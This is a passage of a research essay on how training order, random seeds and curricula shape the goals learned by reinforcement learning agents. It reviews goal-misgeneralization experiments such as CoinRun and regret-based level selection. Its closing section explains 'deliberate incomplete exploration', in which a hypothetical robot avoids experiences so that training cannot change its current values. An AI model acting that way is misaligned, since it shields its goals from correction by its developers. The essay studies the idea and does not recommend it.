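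| DreamerV2, 20 control tasks | Default | 687 (669–720) | 633 (621–649) |
| DreamerV2, 20 control tasks | 5 × default | 617 (604–629) | 700 (674–728) |
| DreamerV2, 20 control tasks | 10 × default | 534 (509–551) | 673 (660–687) |

For MBPO, only the Humanoid intervals are clearly separate. The Hopper and Walker2d intervals overlap, and HalfCheetah again seems unaffected. At the default update rate, resets reduced the Humanoid score from 4,012 to 3,123. The DreamerV2 results are clearer. Resets lowered scores at the default rate and raised them at the higher ones. But when Qiao and colleagues took the best results over all update rates, DreamerV2 scored 762 without resets and 783 with them, and the intervals overlap widely. A designer could get much of the benefit by training the world model less often.

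Further measurements support the idea that the problem lay in the world model. With resets, its predictions became more accurate both for the data in the buffer late in training and for data from a separate, well-trained agent. In another test, Qiao and colleagues began a new run with data gathered by a poorly performing agent, and it learned faster than a run that began with random actions. This shows that the poor agent's data was useful, but the test is weaker than the comparable one by Nikishin and colleagues, because data from a trained agent is likely to be better than random data anyway.

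This case matters for brain-like AGI because Byrnes's hypothetical agent also has a world model and a separate value function, and an error in the first can spread to the second. Suppose the cleaning robot's world model overfits to a few early mornings when the hallway door was locked. If the value function trains on trips simulated by that model, it will learn that the hallway is worth little, even though its own learning works properly. Correcting the world model later won't correct the value function until it trains on new simulations. An engineer who looked for faults only in the value function would miss the cause.

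Existing model-based agents do not yet match Byrnes's picture. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. Its world model, critic and actor all train at the same time on replayed experience, and it learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. But it uses simulation only in training, and its actor chooses each action without comparing plans. Hafner and colleagues noticed that the random starting weights could make the system predict large rewards, which delayed learning. Setting the weights of the final layers to zero largely solved the problem. This is another example of starting weights affecting what an agent does early on.

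Resets might be hard to use on a more general system. Replacing much of its world model would erase knowledge, and relearning that knowledge would require a record of the system's past experience. Hussing and colleagues make a similar point about any agent that cannot store everything it has seen. Qiao and colleagues expect resets to be difficult in complex networks such as transformers, the kind used in language models.

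### Impaired learning and different values

The experiments with control tasks and games mainly measure return, so they show impaired learning more directly than different learned values. Value estimates can diverge without changing an agent's preferences, because multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave their order unchanged. Real divergence is less uniform and usually harms behaviour.

One run that Nikishin and colleagues examined comes closer to a difference in values. A DrQ agent had to swing a pole upright and received reward only when it succeeded. It succeeded in about 2% of its attempts, so its buffer contained rewards, but its critic had settled on nearly useless estimates and did not learn from those rewards. As a result, the agent's value function failed to reflect the only outcome that was rewarded. With resets, the agent learned to do the task almost perfectly. However,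 the agent without resets was also incompetent, and it did not pursue another goal instead.

It might be better to look for competent agents with different goals in the unaffected tasks than in the failures. Two agents that run well in cheetah-run could still prefer different things when the task changes.

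## When training leaves the goal open

Competent agents with the same reward function can still pursue different things, like the robots that head for docks and those that head for green lamps. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralization for cases in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what earns reward. An agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has a capability failure instead.

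An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, an expert partner always took the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order. The agent kept following and accumulated so many penalties that it would have done better by standing still, even though it could observe its past rewards.

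### Goals that fit the same training

Goal misgeneralization depends on underspecification, which means that training does not single out one solution. Shah and colleagues give a small example outside reinforcement learning, in which an assistant learns a traveller's tastes from past bookings. It scores each flight by adding up a weight for each unit of cost, a weight for each stop and a weight for flying at night. The traveller's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, so it likes expensive flights and night flights. Both sets of weights explain the first booking:

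| Flight | Cost | Score with true weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, at night (chosen) | 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night | 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day | 8 | −13 | 3 |

They explain the second booking too, because the traveller again chose the only non-stop flight. But if the next choice is between a non-stop day flight at 4 and a non-stop night flight at 9, the traveller wants the day flight and the assistant books the night flight.

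Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formalize this idea for reinforcement learning. They list every state the agent visited in training and the action the trained agent takes there. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which all those actions are the best available. In the robot's case, the set includes rewards for docks and rewards for green lamps. If the agent cannot reach some part of the world from its training states, a reward function can assign any rewards there and remain in the set.

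The set of goals that fit an agent's training depends on which states the agent visited, so two agents with the same reward function can have different sets. If a robot finds a dock whose lamp has failed and learns to go there anyway, pure lamp-seeking no longer fits its training. For a robot that never finds such a dock, seeking lamps and seeking docks both still fit.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) instead defines ambiguity as a property of the training environment. An environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective in other situations.

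Neither definition identifies the goal an agent will learn. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the compatible set, but they present this as a simplification. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are easier to learn, such as those that depend on simple visual features or offer more frequent signs of progress. If they are right, separate training runs might reliably lead to the same wrong goal.

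### How the content of experience selects a goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Agents with different random seeds did the same, so the wrong goal came from the design of the levels and the way these networks learn, rather than from chance in a particular run.

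The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to pursue the coin, and larger shares increased this further. To interpret the failures, the researchers also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so they had not ignored it completely.

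When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their original agent scored about the same whether or not the coin was visible. Training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents pursue coins throughout the level. The reward rule was the same in all these versions, so a small change in experience led agents to learn a different goal.

A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, but the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to check for this by also scoring the agent on the suspected wrong goal. Its agents that missed the cheese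 still reached the corner competently, so they had not simply lost the ability to navigate.

CoinRun also shows that the way researchers measure learned values matters. The critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The agent therefore valued reaching the wall if judged by its critic, but going right if judged by its behaviour.

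In another experiment, Shah and colleagues changed the agents' experience without moving any objects. Their monster gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of 1, and a collision with a monster gives a reward of −1. Shields give no reward, but each one destroys a monster on contact. A good agent therefore collects shields while monsters remain and concentrates on apples afterwards.

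The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25 steps had little experience of a world without them. In the test, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. They misgeneralized only partially, since they did not pursue shields at every opportunity. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

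Shah and colleagues point out that the short episodes contained enough information to tell the goals apart, because the agents received rewards for apples and never for picking up a shield. But always preferring shields worked well enough in those episodes that training did not correct it. An agent that also learned an explicit model of which events bring reward might have avoided the mistake.

These results concern the content of experience, not its order, because the agents with short episodes lacked a kind of situation that the others saw regularly. The published figures are also averages over eight training runs for each episode length, so they show little about how much individual agents differed.

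An agent's own progress can also change what it experiences. In another grid, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned continuously and the environment never reset. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward, so its rewards were consistent with both a goal of chopping sustainably and a goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the grid and got almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered from the same early tendency.

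### Changing only the random seed

To test whether chance alone can select a goal, researchers have to repeat training on the same task many times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this with more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They started from another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Those agents usually chose the gem, suggesting that they had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

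Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the original test was flawed. The program shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with no dead ends and objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

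The researchers measured competence by how long an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object can step on the other by accident, and a test with an invisible object showed this happened about 20% of the time. They therefore counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

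Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several competent ones had no preference. The agents disagreed much more when the line was green. Many preferred the line and others the gem, even though they had all learned the same task from the same reward function and most remained competent.

The explanation seems to lie in how the agents detect colour. A digital image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will also recognise a green line, while one that relies on the red channel will not. When agents chose between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. These choices explained 56% of the variation in how often the same agents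 chose a yellow gem over a red line.

This makes it less clear that the agents have different values. An agent that relies on the green channel may barely detect a red line, so it may choose the gem without preferring gems to lines. But the channel explanation is incomplete. Agents trained to reach a red line had only one channel to use, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain.

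Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare outcomes by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and testing each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They describe such outliers as occurring on a scale of 1 in 500. A single case in 512 is weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly lie between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. But it shows that a developer could train dozens of agents without seeing every preference the procedure can produce.

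The study is strong evidence that the reward function and training procedure alone did not determine these preferences. It does not isolate the effect of the order of experience, because the seed set both the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on.

### Separating starting weights from order

Researchers have separated these causes more cleanly in networks that learn from fixed data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the training data perfectly by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they were properly nested. The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, which only the nesting check rejects.

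For each network design, the experiment combined five sets of starting weights with three orders of the same data. Every model classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, changing only the data order affected scores about as much as changing only the starting weights. Either change often shifted a model's score by 10 percentage points or more, and the largest shifts exceeded 90. This is direct evidence that data order can help determine which of two equally successful rules a network follows. However, the models were classifiers, and a rule for sorting strings is only loosely comparable to a goal.

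Some models followed neither rule on the new strings. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without a pull of the weights towards zero, 18 classified these strings by their first symbol alone. No one-layer model trained with that pull ended up doing so. The first-symbol rule fails on much of the training data, so the 18 models must have used something better there. Other one-layer models seemed to pass through the first-symbol rule early in training. Li and colleagues suspect that it is a remnant of early learning, which the network later suppresses on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If they are right, something learned early can affect behaviour in new situations without being detectable from the training score.

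A larger experiment suggests that no order is good or bad in itself. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the distances and angles between cities. The models finished this stage with almost equal errors. Yang and Park then taught each model a new task using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixed groups, where the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

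To find the cause, they took the starting weights and data orders from ten of these runs and trained models on all 100 combinations. A run's original performance did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order would do with other starting weights (0.02). Success depended on the combination, so the effect of a random order is hard to predict. The same order can help one network and hinder another.

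A designed order can have a more consistent effect. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) compares a structured order with a random one on an arithmetic task, using identical data and computation. The network trained in the structured order got 99.5% of new problems right, while the one trained in the random order got 0.3%. The structured order also produced the same main internal pattern with every seed tested. Like the experiment with cities, this one measures skill rather than goals.

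In language models, order and starting weights also seem to matter about equally, at least for average error. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training five models that differed only in starting weights, five that differed only in data order, and five that differed in both. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082 respectively. Either change alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, although five runs per group are too few for precise estimates.

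Models whose errors differ this little can differ more in what they do after further training. Yang and Park trained all ten seed variants of a 410-million-parameter model from the *PolyPythias* collection on the same facts about fictional people, such as which city each lived in and which country the city was in. They then asked which country certain people lived in, so the models had to combine two facts. The share of correct answers ranged from 30% to 54% across the ten models.

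Evidence about values in language models comes from reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings and often supply the reward in training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and recorded each model's score for every possible one-word answer. The models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

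The difference also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical rating data and settings, and they traced it to the original language models. The two model families differ in both design and earlier training, so the study does not isolate the effect of random starting weights or training order. The study still shows another difficulty in predicting values from reward code. When the reward function is itself a trained network, two developers who use the same ratings and training program can end up with different reward functions.

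### Two goals in either order

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the closest reinforcement learning experiment on order and goals. Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes in a maze, such as a red diamond. They trained 12 agents on one shape each, and 96 on one shape followed by a second. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of shapes, many of which the agents had never seen.

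The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted about 90% of an agent's clear preferences in pairs that the researchers had set aside. Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds.

Order mattered when the two objects shared a feature. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and colour and shape learn equally fast. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.5, divided between red and cross.

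| Order of training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each agent ends up preferring the shape it learned first, because its existing attraction to red left less for the second shape to explain. If the objects are a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 0.5 in either training order. Brown and Young likewise saw no strong order effects in their experiment for objects without a common feature.

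The order of training had a small effect overall. In 87.7% of clear cases, Brown and Young's full model correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. A version that ignored the order of the two stages was right in 87.1% of those cases, and one that ignored the first stage altogether was right in 77.3%. The order of learning therefore mattered much less than what an agent had learned to seek. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence, so a difference between two particular agents could be due to chance, but the averages over many pairs are more reliable.

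The rewarded object changed between stages, so this is not strictly path dependence with a fixed reward function. But a single reward function could produce a similar history if it rewarded both objects and the agent happened to find one of them first.

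## How the order of tasks changes what is learned

Brown and Young chose which shape each agent would learn to reach first. Researchers call such a chosen order or selection of training tasks a curriculum. Designers use curricula mainly when a task is too hard to learn directly. The cleaning robot's owner, for instance, might let it practise near the dock before making it cross the whole building.

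Changing the curriculum can make an agent learn faster without changing what it has learned by the end of training. It can also make the trained agent more or less skilled. Or it can leave the agent equally skilled but pursuing a different goal, which is the only one of these effects that is directly a difference in values. Most experiments measure speed and skill, because a success rate is much easier to record than a goal.

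### Why order can matter

Early success can make a rare reward easier to reach. Suppose the robot starts ten moves from the dock, has to choose between two moves each time, and gets a reward only if every move is right. Moving at random, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. If it starts five moves away, it succeeds once in 32. Once it has learned those five moves, it can start from ten moves away and again succeed once in 32, because it has to guess only the first five. Learning the whole route this way takes about 64 attempts on average. Roboticists call this method a reverse curriculum, because training starts near the goal and works backwards.

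If the robot explores forever, it learns the same route with or without the curriculum, and the curriculum only saves time. If it stops exploring after 500 attempts, the curriculum can also affect its final skill. For example, if one success is enough to teach the robot the moves, 61% of robots trained without the curriculum never reach the dock, while fewer than one in 1,000 fail when given 250 attempts at each distance.

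Learning one task can also help or hinder the learning of others. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, divide the value of a period of training on one task into three parts:

value = progress on that task + immediate effect on other tasks + effect on what later training achieves

A curriculum can weight progress on each task in proportion to the task's importance. Many automatic curricula choose the task on which the agent has recently improved most, without considering how training on it would help with other tasks. Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model to estimate which of 256 goals in the game Craftax would help with which others, and used its answers to choose tasks. When the aim was to reach one difficult goal, agents trained this way made substantial progress on goals where agents trained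 with the usual method made little or none. When the aim was to do well on all the goals, the gains were modest for agents that could use only basic actions and larger for agents that could reuse whole behaviours they had already learned. The benefit of a curriculum therefore depends partly on how the agent carries skills from one task to the next.

Later updates can also overwrite earlier learning, even when the mix of tasks stays the same. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes language models that lose the ability to solve some problems as reinforcement learning continues on the same kind of problem. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Bell and Lawrence that reordering the same set of tasks can significantly change how much a network forgets.

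### The first level of Super Mario

Game designers often praise the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* for teaching the game's rules in a sensible order. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) tested this by rebuilding the level and cutting it into six segments. The first is open ground with a single enemy, the fourth has nine enemies in clusters, and the last has a staircase, two pipes and two enemies. They trained agents on the original order, the reverse order and ten random orders, keeping the contents and the reward function the same. An agent received 100 for reaching the flagpole, −50 for dying and 0.5 for each step to the right, with small bonuses for hitting blocks and defeating enemies.

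Their main agent used a Monte Carlo method. It kept a table of the average return that followed each action and updated the table only when an attempt ended. They also trained a DQN agent, which uses a neural network and a replay buffer. Each run lasted 10,000 attempts, and the researchers counted a run as a failure if the agent won fewer than 10% of the last 500.

| Order of segments | Monte Carlo win rate | Monte Carlo failures | Attempts before Monte Carlo won half the time | DQN win rate |
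|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 0 of 10 runs | 2,771 | 76.4% |
| Random | 89.0% | 1 of 50 runs | 3,333 | 76.2% |
| Reversed | 48.5% | 4 of 10 runs | 6,586 | 77.0% |

Ponnock and Ho attribute the Monte Carlo results to early success. On the original level, an agent that still acts mostly at random has a good chance of surviving the opening and sometimes finishes. On the reversed level, it usually dies early and learns little about what comes later. Meanwhile, its exploration rate shrinks by 0.1% with every attempt and reaches its minimum of 1% after about 4,600 attempts. The agent's use of plain averages probably makes this worse, because early deaths count as much as later successes and low estimates recover slowly.

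Two of the random orders differ only in whether the segment with nine enemies comes third or fourth. Agents won 95.2% of attempts when it came fourth and 64.5% when it came third. But there were only five runs for each order, and one of the five in which the segment came third failed completely.

Ponnock and Ho conclude that the original order is uniquely reliable, which goes further than their results support. Like the original, nine of the ten random orders had no failures, and the best of them matched the original's win rate. The experiment gives better evidence that a few orders are bad than that the original is special.

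The segments are also hard to treat as a sequence of lessons because they are parts of one level, and an agent reaches the second only if it survives the first. The researchers tested each agent on its own rearranged level, so the results might only reflect that the reversed level is harder to play. The DQN results count against this, since those agents won about as often on every arrangement. A cleaner test would train agents on different arrangements and score them all on the same one.

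Ponnock and Ho attribute the absence of any effect on DQN to its replay buffer, which hides the order in which experience arrived. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The buffer held 50,000 steps and a winning attempt takes nearly 200, so it had room for only a few hundred full attempts out of 10,000. Unlike the Monte Carlo agent, DQN also updated during attempts, shared what it learned between similar situations, and never reduced its exploration below 5%. Isolating the buffer's effect would require removing it and changing nothing else.

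The order comparison measured only speed, return and win rate. In a separate comparison on the original level, Ponnock and Ho also counted what agents did on the way to the flagpole. Monte Carlo agents broke about four bricks per attempt, and Q-learning agents broke 1.3. DQN agents defeated 1.4 enemies, while agents trained with the other methods defeated more than three. Similar counts for each order might have shown whether agents that won equally often had also learned the same habits.

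### Overwriting and the advantage of the last task

An agent in the Mario experiment had to get through the early material to reach the rest. When a designer presents every task directly, the most recent task can have the advantage instead. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on invented stories about people who give, lend, break and repair objects. The model had to work out, for example, who owned a ball at the end. Problems were harder when the answer depended on more events or the story contained more distractions. The model received no reward for a wrong answer, 0.2 for a correct one, and another 0.8 if its reasoning steps were also correct.

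Every version used the same budget of 220,000 tasks. In one, the model saw all difficulties mixed. In the others, it went through three blocks from easy to hard, three blocks from hard to easy, or more, narrower blocks from easy to hard. Mixing worked best overall, followed by three blocks and then the narrower blocks. When the blocks differed in the number of events, the mixed version solved 6.1 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than the three-block version. The gap was 7.5 points for problems that required reasoning forwards from events and 10.1 points for working out a missing event. There was no clear difference on two other kinds of problem, both about family relationships.

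Reversing the blocks changed which skills the model kept. It did better on whichever problems came last, hard or easy, but neither order matched training on the mixture across the whole range of difficulty. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to recency, because no later update overwrites what the model learned from the final block. The agent with a constant step size showed the same effect on a smaller scale, since its latest reward always carried the most weight.

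Zhu and colleagues reject the rival explanation, that easy problems provide a foundation for hard ones, because the mixture has no foundation stage and still did better. That argument is weak by itself, since a foundation might help while forgetting does more harm. The hard-to-easy version is better evidence, because a recency effect should make it favour easy problems, and it did. A further test, in which 20% of each later block consisted of problems from earlier blocks, is also better evidence. In the easy-to-hard version, this helped most with the easier problems, which the model had otherwise begun to forget.

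These findings come from one training run per version, on a model with 107 million parameters. The published error margins account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between runs, so gaps of a few points may not be reliable. Switching between blocks also uses up some of the fixed training budget, and a longer run might make up for this.

Order seems to matter less when a training method protects earlier skills. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a simulated robot learned the same eight tasks in four different orders, using a method designed to do this. Depending on the order, its final success rate ranged only from 74.6% to 78.9%, and its performance on earlier tasks fell by 1.0 to 5.7 points. Four orders are too few to rule out another with much worse results, as the Mario results show.

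Which order looks better can also depend on the test. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) compared the two possible orders of two training stages for a language model, and one order led to higher accuracy on long answers but lower accuracy on short ones.

### The same steps in a random order

A curriculum might work only because it gives the agent practice on related tasks, regardless of their order. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, tested this with simulated bodies that had to move the way different users preferred. The users were computer programs, each with a preferred speed and, in some versions, a preferred height or energy use. Kim and Choi trained a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices between pairs of short movements.

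Some of these reward models were very hard to learn from directly. For a user who wanted a two-legged runner to reach a speed of 5, direct training produced a satisfaction score of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extending training to 3.2 million steps made no difference, so short training alone does not explain the low score.

Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, trains for users who are easier to satisfy before it trains for such users. It trains an agent for one user, saves a copy, and checks how well every saved copy would suit each remaining user. It sets aside users whom no copy serves reasonably well. It then picks the worst-served of the others and trains further from the copy that suits that user best.

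To find out whether the order mattered, Kim and Choi shuffled the intermediate steps in the sequence of users that led to each difficult target. They kept the number of steps and the training budget for each step the same.

| Target speed | Satisfaction with the discovered order | Satisfaction with a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.613 | 0.428 |
| 3.75 | 0.559 | 0.212 |
| 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.159 |
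| 4.75 | 0.441 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.128 |

At a speed of 5, even the shuffled steps did far better than direct training, so practice on other users' preferences helped in any order. The discovered order scored more than three times as high as the shuffled one. CurriPO had picked that order because each step suited the agent's current abilities, so its higher score was expected, but the size of the gap shows that the same practice can be much less useful in a poor order.

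The reward model changes at each step, so the full sequence is not an example of path dependence under a fixed reward function. Kim and Choi came closer to testing this when they trained agents on the same user's reward model from different saved copies. In some cases, satisfaction fell when training began from an earlier copy but rose substantially when it began from a copy trained for someone else. An agent's history therefore affected what it learned from the same reward model. The training method may explain part of this effect. It adds a small penalty for moving away from the copy where each step began, so agents with different starting points have slightly different objectives.

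It is also unclear whether these agents differed in skill or in goal. The satisfaction score falls quickly as the runner's speed departs from the target, so a low score could mean that the agent fell over or that it ran well at a speed the user did not want. The second case would be more like a difference in learned values.

### Choosing levels by regret

The best evidence that a curriculum can change an agent's goal comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The paper compares training on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture with training on levels selected for high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible agent would. The reward function is the same in both cases.

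In one maze environment, a mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner usually gets it. Suppose that in one level the cheese is ten steps from the mouse and outside the corner. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best possible return is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret, the difference between the best possible return and its own, is about 0.91. In an ordinary level its regret is 0. A program that searches for levels with high regret will therefore keep giving this mouse levels where the cheese is outside the corner.

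The paper proves two theorems about this difference. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops once an agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of levels, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 in each of those, or 0.01 on average across all levels, so it counts as fully trained. If the cheese is later away from the corner in 95% of levels and the mouse loses 0.5 in each of those, its average loss is 0.475. The first theorem generalizes the training example: some agent that pursues the wrong goal will pass whenever the levels that reveal the wrong goal are no more common than the permitted error, although training will not necessarily produce such an agent.

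The second theorem covers agents whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle take the best route in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A mouse within 0.01 of that minimum loses at most 0.01 on average in any mixture of levels, including one where the cheese is never in the corner. The guarantee covers only levels that the search could have chosen, assumes that the reward is correct in all of them, and weakens if the agent cannot see everything that matters.

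The experiments tested how closely real training methods approach this ideal. When training levels were selected at random, agents in the corner maze generalised wrongly unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of them. The threshold was also about 10% in a game where agents collected keys to open chests. Most training levels in that game had few keys and many chests, and agents that generalised wrongly collected too many keys when chests were scarce. In a third game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to seek the dish. Placing the cheese away from the dish in 1% of training levels was enough to prevent this. Training for much longer helped only slightly in that game.

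Regret-based selection lowered these thresholds. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of levels were revealing, and some worked with fewer. The most advanced version also made altered copies of useful levels and used a program that calculated the exact best possible return. It was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

Designers usually cannot calculate the best possible return, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had achieved in a level. In the game with keys and chests, this sometimes made regret-based selection worse than random selection. An agent rarely does well by luck when there are few chests, so the estimate was too low and the program failed to select the levels that mattered. No version could find revealing levels missing from the original mixture unless it could create them by altering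 others.

The main results are average returns over several runs, which show where performance drops but not what share of agents learned the wrong goal. The researchers also moved the cheese around a single maze while always starting the mouse in the same place. The mouse found the cheese in more of these places as revealing levels became more common or the selection method improved. The change could therefore be partial, with a mouse reaching the cheese in some parts of the maze and missing it in others.

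### Is this an effect of order?

These agents learned different goals from the same reward function, but most of the difference probably came from which levels they saw rather than the order they saw them in. Regret-based selection usually made revealing levels much more common than in the original mixture. Random selection also worked, without any particular order, once the mixture contained enough of those levels. The second theorem does not involve order either, since it applies to any agent with low worst-case regret, however it was trained.

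Order may still have contributed. The selection program responds to the agent's current mistakes, so a corner-seeking mouse gets more levels with the cheese elsewhere, and fewer once it has learned to look for cheese. To separate the effect of the order from the effect of which levels were chosen, a researcher could shuffle all the levels that such a program chose and train a new agent on them. If the new agent learned to seek cheese equally well, order would not matter. The main experiments do not include this control.

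The additive model that Brown and Young used shows how training order alone could change a goal under a fixed reward function. Suppose the cleaning robot also adds up the values of features, and learns equally fast about docks and lamps. Every dock gives a reward of 1, but some have a green lamp above them. The robot trains on one kind of dock until it estimates the reward correctly, and then trains on the other.

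| Order of training | Value of a dock | Value of a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Docks with lamps, then docks without | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Docks without lamps, then docks with | 1.0 | 0 |

In the top row, the robot first divides the credit between dock and lamp. Training on docks without lamps then raises the dock's value to 1 but leaves the lamp's unchanged. In the bottom row, the robot already credits the dock with the whole reward when the first lamp appears, so the lamp gains no value. Both robots value an unlit dock correctly, but only the first would be drawn to a lamp in an empty room. If lit docks are easier to find, a designer who starts with easy cases would produce the first robot.

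Further training on a mix of lit and unlit docks removes the difference. When the first robot returns to a lit dock, it expects a reward of 1.5 and receives 1, so the values of the dock and the lamp each fall by 0.25. Returning to an unlit dock then restores the dock's value to 1 and leaves the lamp's at 0.25. Each further round halves the lamp's value. The first robot stays attracted to lamps only if it stops visiting lit docks before this correction is complete.

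## Whether early values survive later training

The robot that had come to value green lamps would lose that attraction if it returned to lit docks, but it had no preference about whether to return. An agent that understood how it learns could predict this and might stay away to keep valuing the lamps.

### Staying away on purpose

Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, a reason that doesn't depend on thinking that smoking is unpleasant. If he smoked, his brain might register a strong reward, and its learning algorithm would then give him a desire to smoke again. He prevents that update by never smoking.

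The greedy agent that abandoned the better of two options would go back if it learned the true payoff. But if Byrnes learned that cigarettes are even more rewarding than he thinks, he would have another reason to avoid them.

A calculation shows how such an agent departs from its reward function. Suppose a more capable cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each room it cleans and, through a programmer's oversight, 3 for each hour it spends in front of a television. It has never watched television and wants only clean rooms. It works out that one evening of television would leave it with a craving, after which it would clean one room a day and watch for nine hours, instead of cleaning ten rooms. Over 100 days it compares the two futures:

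| | Rooms cleaned | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never watches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Watches once and is hooked | 100 | 2,800 |

The robot wants clean rooms now and judges possible futures by that goal, so it leaves the television off. If it wanted reward for its own sake, it would turn the television on.

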